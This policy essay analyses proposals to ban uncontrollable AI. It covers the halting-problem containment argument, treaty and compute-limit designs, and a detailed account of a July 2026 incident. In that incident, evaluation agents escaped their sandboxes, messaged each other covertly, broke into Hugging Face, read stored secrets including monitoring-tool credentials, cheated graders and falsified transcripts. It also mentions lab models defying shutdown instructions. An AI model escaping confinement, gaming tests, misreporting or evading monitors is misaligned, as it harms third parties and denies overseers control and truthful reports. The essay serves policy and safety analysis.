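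Some AI systems might be impossible to control by any means. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use a well-known result in the theory of computation to argue that this is true in principle of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

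Alfonseca and colleagues transfer that result from halting to harm:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, runs a routine that certainly harms someone. Running T is harmless in itself, because at that stage it has no connection to the outside world.
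3. The new program harms people if and only if T halts on I. If T runs for ever, the computer never reaches the harmful routine.
4. Give the new program to the harm checker. If the checker reports harm, T halts. If it reports no harm, T runs for ever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So no perfect harm checker can exist.

They define a superintelligence as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its action would predictably harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a harm checker. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could be as complex as any program's input. Checking the superintelligence would then require checking arbitrary programs, which step 5 rules out.

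The proof is sound, but it shows less than the paper's title claims. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge makes the standard objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure settles every mathematical statement. Proofs about particular programs also extend well beyond toy examples, since engineers have formally verified that an operating system meets its specification.

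Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, including some that schedule trains. But they think a machine that could help with epidemics or poverty would need a fully general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole world as its input, which verification cannot handle. CSER replies that developers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, yet nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle.

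Another gap between the theorem and the ban is that the theorem concerns only a guard that must stop every harmful action and let through every harmless one. A guard that blocks everything, or one that lets through only actions it can prove safe, is easy to build and never misses a harmful action. Its only mistakes are false alarms. The theorem rules out perfect safety without any loss of usefulness, and the paper accepts that trade-off in discussing isolation, where it says that sealing a superintelligence off completely might mean giving up its benefits. In the best case, according to the paper, a checker would still have an arbitrarily small but positive rate of error.

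A ban that relied on this theorem would therefore have a weak foundation. But the rebuttal gives regulators little reassurance, because it concerns systems built to be checked, and today's leading models aren't. Developers train these models instead of programming their behaviour line by line, then often give them tools to run code the models write themselves. CSER concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

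Verifying the enclosure looks more promising than verifying the model inside it, because an enclosure is ordinary software with a fairly simple job. But even a perfect enclosure can't stop the system from influencing the outside world if people read what it writes and act on it. Alfonseca and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as a sign that an AI that only answers questions might still persuade someone to let it out.

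### Four hard cases

Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, anyone running a copy can stop that copy by closing a program, but no one can stop them all. If a ban on uncontrollable systems applies to each copy, the model passes, even if it would be dangerous in the hands of someone who removed its safeguards. If the ban applies to the model as a whole, every open-weight model fails, including a small one that sorts holiday photos, and the law would in effect ban publishing model weights. Drafters could avoid both results by also asking what a copy that can't be recalled is able to do, but the test would then depend partly on capability.

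A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, can be predictable and still be hard to control. It may contain no AI, and an analyst can read its code and predict exactly what it will do. Yet its author may be unable to stop or contain it an hour after releasing it. A definition of "uncontrollable" based on unpredictability would therefore exclude worms, while one based on whether people can stop or contain a system would include them, along with other malicious software that criminal law already deals with. Adding AI could make a worm harder to stop. Defenders can halt a simple worm by closing the one route it uses, but a worm carrying a capable AI model might search for another route.

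A system that conceals its intentions is more troubling. It could pass any test of the off switch by shutting down at once whenever someone asks, while hiding what it intends to do between shutdowns. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which records a closed discussion among 76 experts in London in December 2025, identifies this as an obstacle to any red line on loss of control, because a system may behave well under test while pursuing other goals in the background, and current monitoring tools may not detect it. Such a system is arguably not controlled, even though its operators can stop it. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the operators' sensing has failed. They have no reason to intervene until it is too late, and they cannot correct a fault they do not know exists.

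The last case is a group of agents that can each be stopped individually. Stopping one achieves little if the others continue its work from notes it left them. To stop the group, someone has to know which agents belong to it and halt them at about the same time. If several companies run the agents, there might be no one who can stop them all. A law that tests agents one at a time would pass every agent in such a group, even if no one could stop the group as a whole.

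### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Events of this last kind have already happened at one company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in closed environments and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped these environments, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

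Most of what outsiders know about the agents' conduct comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack.

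Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most of them already had the correct answer by cheating and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

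OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. One of its teams saw some of the behaviour in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI took that service offline, cancelled the credentials the agents had obtained and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had set up a new way to communicate and were back on the internet.

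The intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and apparently nobody at OpenAI ended it. METR found that activity wound down after many runs finished early on 12 July, but does not know why so many finished then. Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion driven from start to finish by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests at that point.

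Separate activity inside its own network alerted OpenAI on 19 July. By then, agents there had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool, according to Axios. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations that day. In its technical report, OpenAI states that by 23 July staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

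These agents were uncontrolled rather than uncontrollable, in the sense that OpenAI could stop them. The evaluations ended once it decided to end them, and the three weeks lost after 27 June resulted from human judgement. The straggler on 29 July is a reason for some caution, because an off switch doesn't help with a copy that nobody knows is running. The agents had also obtained credentials for a tool that OpenAI used to watch for intruders. If they had used these to stop the tool from detecting intrusions, OpenAI might have taken much longer to act.

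The strongest evidence for calling an AI system "uncontrollable" concerns confinement. OpenAI had tested and validated the enclosure, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and did so again within about a day of the tests restarting. However, OpenAI's engineers had left a controlled opening so that the agents could install the software they needed. On 20 July OpenAI blocked all outgoing network connections from the affected research environment, which it could have done earlier. The escapes are therefore weaker evidence that the agents would have escaped a sealed enclosure.

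The evidence on whether the agents can be corrected is mixed. The early-July repair changed their surroundings but not their tendencies, so they looked for another way out. OpenAI later reported that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it tested them with the instructions and software of its public products. That suggests the behaviour can be corrected, though among tens of thousands of agents, some could still misbehave after a hundredfold reduction. Training may also have made the behaviour worse. In one run, the agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and some received rewards for cheating that way.

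It is harder to say whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour. Agents in the same tests reacted differently to the same messages. Some refused to take part, and one reasoned that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical", while another had doubts but went ahead when a fellow agent told it to. However, operators may not need to predict each agent's behaviour if they can watch it and react in time. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It claims that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the claim benefits from hindsight. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale.

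Much of the evidence that the agents were controllable comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in that conclusion. METR's investigators spent six days on site, relied on AI tools that were often unreliable to read the transcripts, and did not check OpenAI's claims about its own response.

The published definitions give different verdicts on the same facts:

| Definition | What it requires | Do the July agents meet it? |
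|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably: shutdown worked, but direction failed for weeks |
| International AI Safety Report | Systems outside anyone's control, with no clear path back | No: OpenAI regained control |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any one of several departures from instructions, rules or intended scope | Yes, several times over |
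| Stix and colleagues | A degree of severity and persistence | Probably a deviation, the mildest degree |

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" showing that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the METR investigators used the same phrase in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. People who accept that description can still disagree about whether a ban would have covered the agents.

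### A test that works before anyone is harmed

All the verdicts in that table came after the event. A ban needs a test that developers can run beforehand. But testing can also be dangerous. The July intrusion happened during a safety evaluation.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can list the ways a system might fail, estimate a probability for each and combine them. This doesn't work for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings. Someone listing the possible failures in the July tests probably would not have included 700 agents attacking another company over a scoring rule that did not exist.

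A legal test would therefore probably have to examine the means of control. Inspectors could start a few copies without the operator's knowledge, then order the operator to halt every running copy within ten minutes. They could test correction by planting a fault, letting the developer remove it and checking whether it returned. An outside team could test confinement by placing the system in its enclosure, with a dummy network around it, and rewarding it for getting out.

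Every such test needs a pass mark, and statistics limit how much a pass can show. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, an inspector can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be nearly one in 1,000, so an operator that then launched 20,000 agents might see about 20 of them fail. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but in July, agents that had found a way out told the others about it.

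Some systems would fail the test without deserving a ban. The photo-sorting model fails any drill that requires its developer to recall every copy. The chatbot that gets round a guardrail fails if the law counts every departure from instructions as a failure. The result also depends on whether inspectors test the bare model or the complete product with its safeguards. Jackson and colleagues would assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, because that is what causes the harm. Inspectors who test the bare model could fail a product whose safeguards work well, but those who test the product learn little about what happens once somebody copies the model and removes the safeguards.

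Other systems would pass testing and still turn out to be uncontrollable. A model that conceals its plans would pass if it behaved well whenever it detected a test, and agents would pass if inspectors examined them one at a time. An enclosure can pass every trial and later fail because of a flaw the testers didn't know about, as OpenAI's did.

A stricter pass mark lets fewer uncontrollable systems through but bans more controllable ones. Suppose that ten systems in 1,000 are uncontrollable, and that a test catches nine of them but also wrongly fails 5% of the rest. It would miss one uncontrollable system and ban about 50 controllable ones, which would make up roughly 85% of all the systems banned. If the worst an uncontrollable system could do was break into a database, 50 controllable systems would be a lot to lose for the sake of catching nine. A legislator might well accept that loss,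 and ask for a stricter test, if an uncontrollable system could copy itself beyond anyone's reach.

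## Four ways to write the prohibition

Any test of whether people can control an AI system will pass some dangerous systems and fail some harmless ones. A drafter may therefore prefer to forbid something easier to identify. Published proposals do this in four ways, by forbidding a level of ability, particular behaviours, training with large amounts of computing power, or release without proof of safety.

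A single invented system illustrates the differences. Suppose a company trains an agent using 5×10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations, a common measure of the size of a training run). In tests, the agent copies itself to another machine without help, but it also shuts down every time someone orders it to. The training run is not unusually large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about the same figure for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025.

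### Forbidding a level of ability

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to the same effect, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. No country has enacted such a ban.

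The statement would not forbid the hypothetical agent, because copying a file to another machine doesn't require anything near superintelligence. The agent would be legal even if it ignored every shutdown order. Many signatories fear losing control of AI, but this kind of ban covers only systems above a certain level of ability, where they expect control to fail.

That level is hard to locate. A ban on development has to apply before anyone builds the system, yet Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict what an AI will be able to do before training it. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which an inspector could not safely test directly.

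The draft avoids the problem by presuming that a developer who breaks the treaty's training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This makes the ban workable, but in practice officials would enforce the training limits and seldom need the definition of superintelligence.

### Forbidding behaviours

Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Its signatories, who included ten Nobel laureates, want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

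The campaign left the choice of lines to governments. Its suggestions include lines against uses of AI by people, such as mass surveillance and social scoring, and against behaviours that a system should never engage in, even if asked, such as replicating autonomously. Another candidate is a line against systems that nobody can terminate. Whether the invented agent would be forbidden depends on which of these lines governments adopt. A line against self-replication would forbid it, but a line against systems that nobody can terminate would not, at least as long as its copies also obey orders.

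IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is more specific. It came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and it proposes that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions
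- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of these lines

The hypothetical agent crosses the line on copying, even though it obeys shutdown orders. Because the scientists wrote "able to", the company is in breach as soon as it has such an agent, even if no copy leaves the laboratory. However, if the testers had given the agent a server and a password and told it to copy itself, the same copying would not show a breach, because people had approved and helped, so an inspector would need to know how the company ran the test.

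The line on power seeking differs because it forbids actions. A company could own a system capable of seizing power and break no rule until the system tried. Lawyers could also argue at length over what "unduly" means.

The prohibition on deception targets systems that hide their intentions, one of the hard cases discussed earlier, but tests would mostly catch systems that deceive badly.

A behaviour ban usually takes effect after training, when testers discover what the system can do. IDAIS would have governments register models and training runs above certain sizes, so that regulators know which systems to examine. Developers would have to show convincingly, through thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will not behave in the banned ways. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

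### Forbidding the inputs

A compute ban doesn't require finding out what a system can do. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group whose members think that artificial superintelligence (ASI) built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, have drafted a treaty. Article I bars member countries from developing or deploying ASI, or trying to, and requires them to stop anyone in their jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce ASI, member countries must also avoid "activities that materially advance toward ASI".

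Article IV turns this into numbers:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government must report the training run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval.
- For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, any further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

Training the hypothetical agent would take 5×10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit. The company may not start training it, so no one finds out whether it would have copied itself.

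If the company had finished training before the treaty took effect, however, it could keep running the agent but add no more than 10²³ FLOP of training, 2% of the original amount. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The parameters of many of them are public, so a treaty could not realistically stop people from using them.

The draft's chip rules are meant to make secret training impossibly slow. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find, list and consolidate these clusters. They would track new chips from the factory onwards and would normally refuse to sell any to countries outside the treaty. (How inspectors might find a cluster that somebody had hidden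 is a matter for the discussion of verification.)

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training the hypothetical agent on the largest undeclared cluster would therefore take about ten years.

But a fixed limit gets weaker as researchers find ways to train equally capable systems with less computing power. The draft relies on an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall about fivefold in a year and a half, and a developer could then build an equally capable agent with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Article VIII therefore also restricts research, including work on much more efficient training methods, training spread over scattered machines, and better AI chips. The drafters describe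 this as controversial and "normally a bad idea", but they think the ban would fail without it.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, even with a well-chosen limit. A large model that only translated documents would be illegal unless it received an exemption. The draft allows exemptions and lists self-driving cars and medical technology as possible examples. Nobody would check models below 10²² FLOP, even though one could copy itself and ignore every order.

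### Forbidding release without proof of safety

In the written statement *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023), an AI researcher with more than 40 years in the field, proposes treating AI like other risky products. Makers of medicines, aircraft, nuclear plants and sandwiches must show that they meet safety criteria before they can sell anything. He would require the same of AI providers, even if they cannot meet the criteria and so cannot sell their systems.

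A provider that could show its product was safe would be free to sell it, so the safety criteria matter a great deal. Russell admits that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would forbid only the systems that threaten humanity's survival. He instead proposes basic requirements for every system, but warns that meeting them would not make a system safe. His list of unacceptable behaviours includes self-replication and breaking into other computers, and a system that did either would have to be removed from the market immediately.

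He also proposes a termination obligation. The provider must have a demonstrably effective method for shutting down the system and any copies it has made, and must use that method when it detects something like self-replication. The invented agent's good record with shutdown orders would help the company, but the company would also have to show that it could find and stop the copies, which the wholesaler in the earlier example could not do.

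The company could not release the agent, then, because it copies itself. It could lawfully train it, keep it and study it, though, and safety researchers may want to study exactly this kind of system. The weakness is that a system can do damage before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test, when nobody was selling anything. A release ban would have prevented that only if the law treated running agents inside the company as deployment. (Sam Altman's September request, that companies wait for strong evidence of safety before *building* a system, would apply earlier than Russell's rule.)

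A release ban also puts the burden of proof on developers, so a product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. In an ordinary prosecution, the state must prove that the company broke the law, and a doubtful case ends in acquittal. IDAIS also wants developers to carry the burden, so its proposal is a behaviour ban with part of a release ban added. A very demanding standard of proof might keep almost every advanced system off the market, since even thousands of trials without a failure cannot show that a system never fails.

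### The agent under each ban

| Design | Does it forbid the agent? | At what stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability ban (Statement on Superintelligence) | No: it is not superintelligent | None |
| Behaviour ban (IDAIS) | Yes: it can copy itself unaided | After training, once tests reveal the copying |
| Compute ban (Scher and colleagues) | Yes: it is five times over the limit | Before training, but not if the company trained it before the treaty |
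| Release ban (Russell) | Yes: it replicates itself | After testing and before deployment or sale |

Three designs forbid the agent, but for different reasons, so a small change to the facts would produce different results. Suppose a second agent took only 5×10²¹ FLOP to train and never copies itself, but ignores every order to shut down. This agent is clearly uncontrollable, yet the ability ban allows it and the compute ban doesn't require anyone to examine it. None of the five IDAIS lines mentions shutdown, though a regulator might argue that resisting it is a way of seeking power. Only Russell's termination obligation clearly forbids the second agent.

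This is a smaller problem for the compute ban than it may seem, because Scher and colleagues want to prevent human extinction, and they consider models trained with about 10²² FLOP harmless so far. A small agent that won't switch off could ruin a business without threatening humanity. But a ban on uncontrollable systems in the ordinary sense of the word would need more than a limit on computing power.

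A treaty could also combine these designs. It could limit training, require tests for self-copying in every system below the limit, and make developers prove before selling a system that they can shut it down. This would create more work for regulators and more ways for a harmless system to be banned.

### What national rules forbid at present

Governments that wanted a global ban could start from prohibitions they already have. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the EU, Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. It identifies 183 provisions on prohibitions and serious-incident monitoring for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Of these, 127 prohibit something, and the rest only require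 monitoring for serious incidents.

The researchers sorted the prohibitions by what they target. A capability prohibition covers what a system can do, however people use it. A use prohibition covers what people do with the system, and an outcome prohibition covers a harmful result. Use prohibitions outnumber capability prohibitions by almost four to one.

The distinction determines when a regulator can act. Enforcing a capability prohibition requires testing the system beforehand. A use prohibition requires no such test, but it does not apply until a person does something forbidden, so Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement "waits on harm". Under a typical use prohibition, the invented agent would be legal until somebody used it for, say, fraud.

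These figures include guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed, and only 22% of the provisions in the researchers' whole collection are in binding law. The researchers recorded one entry per section of each document, so a country can score highly by spreading its rules over many sections. They left out defence and national security, along with the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from. The mapping is good evidence that these governments think mainly in terms of uses, but much weaker evidence of how strictly anyone enforces the prohibitions.

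The strictest prohibitions seem to have the weakest enforcement. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, which allow no exceptions, 27 provide no way to detect a breach. Many are in criminal statutes, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, or in ethics charters, which rely on reputation. Conditional prohibitions more often belong to regimes that already have a supervisor. In the EU, 90% of the prohibitions are conditional.

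Loss of control gets little attention, and the jurisdictions that do address it have no common wording. Schwab and colleagues found four versions:

- Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people.
- An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales covers limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches.
- India's guidelines require a human to approve critical actions.
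- The EU's Code of Practice tells developers in certain circumstances not to proceed.

Each of these has a different threshold and a different trigger. The New South Wales framework comes closest to a test of control because it includes the question of whether a system can be shut down without resistance, but only that state's government agencies must follow it. Only four provisions in the collection call for testing whether people can stop or override a system.

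Existing compute thresholds are too high to cover the invented agent either. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, twice what the agent's training took. Even above that threshold, the Act imposes extra duties, not a ban. California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that these national rules would give negotiators little basis for a treaty on red lines. They think governments can still close many gaps at home before they agree on which capabilities to forbid. A country could, for instance, require developers to report serious incidents.

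### The end-of-2026 target

As of early December 2026, the red-lines campaign's deadline is weeks away, and no intergovernmental text appears to meet the campaign's request. None of the Geneva summary, the September call for control of frontier models and the Paris Call sets out agreed prohibitions. In November, António Guterres gave states a year to produce a framework on AI risks, which ends well after the campaign's deadline.

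Within days of the campaign's launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit, that AI should not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but they did so before the campaign began.

Missing the deadline does not show that the idea has failed, since fifteen months is very little time for a treaty and the campaign may have chosen an early date to hurry governments along. But the world has not yet agreed on any AI red lines beyond voluntary pledges and the nuclear commitment.

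### How a ban would end

A ban under Russell's design never needs to end, because each provider can get its own system onto the market by showing that it meets the criteria. A ban on self-copying could also be permanent, because developers can comply by building systems that don't copy themselves. But a limit on computing power would start to forbid harmless systems if researchers learned how to make large models safe, so a compute treaty needs a way to raise the limit.

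Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes relaxation conditions, for raising the limit, from termination conditions, for ending the whole agreement. Earlier treaties offer little help in writing either. Finke reviewed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specifies when it has achieved its purpose and should lapse. They mostly deal with countries that want to leave early.

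A good relaxation condition should reflect whether the danger has really fallen, and everyone should be able to tell when it has been met. It should also leave governments enough freedom that they are willing to sign, and ideally it should have worked before. Finke gives most weight to accuracy about the danger, but accurate conditions tend to be hard to check:

- A fixed end date is easy to check and has plenty of precedents, but the danger may be just as great when it arrives. Developers who expected the treaty to lapse could also spend its last years preparing enormous training runs.
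- A period without AI incidents is fairly easy to measure. But a quiet period under the limit is weak evidence about what would happen without it, and somebody who wanted to keep the ban could cause incidents on purpose.
- A single global AI project, which would remove the race between companies, is easy to recognise once it exists. However, governments may be reluctant to create such a powerful body, and any country whose participation was essential could block the end of the ban by staying out.
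- Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the most accurate sign. Someone still has to decide how much progress is enough.

The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus, which is a condition about preparedness. To apply it, governments would have to choose which scientists to ask and what to ask them. Finke considers asking an expert council to estimate the risk of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But a government might care more about mass unemployment than the council does, or be willing to accept a greater risk, and would then resent having to obey the council's answer.

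None of the conditions Finke grades covers public buy-in. The statement doesn't specify which countries' publics must agree or how to measure their agreement, and an opinion poll and a parliamentary vote could easily produce different results. Scher and colleagues suggest more concrete conditions, including a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They expect a halt might last decades.

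Finke recommends a much shorter agreement that would let governments put off the hardest question, which is under what conditions to relax the limit on computing power. The limit would apply from the start for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on them by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The idea of settling details later comes from the ozone treaties, although those began without binding cuts.

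The two approaches differ most in what happens if people cannot agree. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the ban continues as long as scientists or the public remain divided. Under Finke's plan, continued disagreement among governments would apparently end the ban after seven years at most. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably be fatal will want the ban to continue by default, while a government that fears that a permanent deadlock would deny it the benefits of AI will want the ban to expire and might otherwise refuse to sign.

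Finke would also allow a country to withdraw at four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the treaty suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The notice period is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke would leave the clause out if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up. Similar clauses have caused trouble. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

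## The argument for a ban and the objections to each step

The argument for banning uncontrollable AI systems has five premises:

1. Developers may soon build AI systems that escape human control.
2. Such a system could do vast and irreversible harm.
3. Nobody can yet show in advance that such a system is safe.
4. Developers will not hold back on their own.
5. What the world would lose by waiting is worth less than what it risks by going ahead.

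Supporters conclude that governments should ban anyone from developing such systems until someone shows that people can control them. Supporters also have to assume that governments could agree on a ban and enforce it, which is a separate dispute.

Much of the evidence comes from two scientific reviews. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 experts advise the Geneva Dialogue, published its *Preliminary Report* in July.

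The two reviews largely agree, but they are not independent. Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the Panel, at least two other Panel members advised on the February report, and the Panel cites it repeatedly. Both co-chairs also publicly support prohibitions: Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and Maria Ressa announced the red-lines call. However, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (The National, 2026) reports Ressa saying that the Panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, and two people would struggle to get 40 scientists from 37 countries to endorse the same exaggeration.

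### How soon such systems could arrive

The Panel relies heavily on a trend from a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, a system that can do a working day's worth of programming today would manage a working month's worth in about 17 to 30 months. AI developers also reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further.

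But a system that can work for a month isn't necessarily able to escape, or inclined to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes whether a system has the abilities it would need to undermine control from how often and why it uses them. Researchers need to measure both, and there is some evidence on each. The Panel reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

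Bengio thinks the Hugging Face intrusion was more serious than a laboratory result. In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he lists three conditions that researchers had long warned about (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it) and says that all three came together in a real system. However, the Panel's default interpretation in the same release is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, a failure that a company can fix without a ban.

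Yann LeCun, a Turing Award-winning AI scientist, doubts that today's methods will lead anywhere near human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him calling large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, "not a viable path" to it. If he is right, the trend in task length could flatten well before systems become very dangerous. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress slows or stops by 2030, but also that it continues at the present rate or accelerates dramatically.

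The reply to LeCun is that escaping control may take much less than human-level intelligence. A computer worm can do it with no intelligence, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments with the abilities that models had in mid-2026. LeCun's doubt also concerns only one method of building AI. The Panel expects the field to move towards "world models", which learn by interacting with their surroundings and can simulate possible futures. A breakthrough in world models could also produce uncontrollable systems, though perhaps later.

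In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, her 2024 response to a UN consultation, Joanna Bryson objects to how people frame the question. She writes that AI is a set of software techniques and digital services, so discussing what "AI" will do is meaningless. She accepts that a rogue system might temporarily escape control. She thinks airline pricing anomalies and "flash crashes" (sudden market falls involving automated trading) are arguably examples, but notes that people have resolved them quickly.

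Her point about language doesn't weaken a premise about particular systems that particular companies build. The flash crashes are a better argument, because the July agents were also eventually switched off. But a pricing program doesn't try to get around the person stopping it. In the July case, just over three weeks also passed between the first alert and OpenAI's decision to start stopping its tests. So there is good evidence that developers *may* build systems that escape control for a time, but much weaker evidence that they will probably soon build one that stays out of control.

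### How bad the harm could be

Whether loss of control is irreversible depends partly on how it is defined. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the narrow definition, in which there is no clear way to regain control. In September the Panel chose a broader one, which requires only that people can't reliably direct, confine or stop a system. This broader definition covers events like July's, from which OpenAI recovered.

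The argument for a ban fails if supporters use the Panel's definition to show that loss of control is likely and the narrower definition to show that it would be terrible. The July agents showed that AI can escape confinement for days, but not that any system can stay beyond human control permanently. Supporters therefore need a reason to think that a recoverable failure could become a permanent one.

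One reason is that better AI may make the problem worse. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel as explaining that developers can often reduce a system's ordinary mistakes by making it more competent, but that better planning can strengthen unwanted behaviour when the system's actions consistently serve a goal its users didn't intend. The other reason is that a failure could spread, and the Panel thinks it could cross organisational and national borders. The wholesaler in the earlier example might then need help from a server company in another country, where nobody is required to respond.

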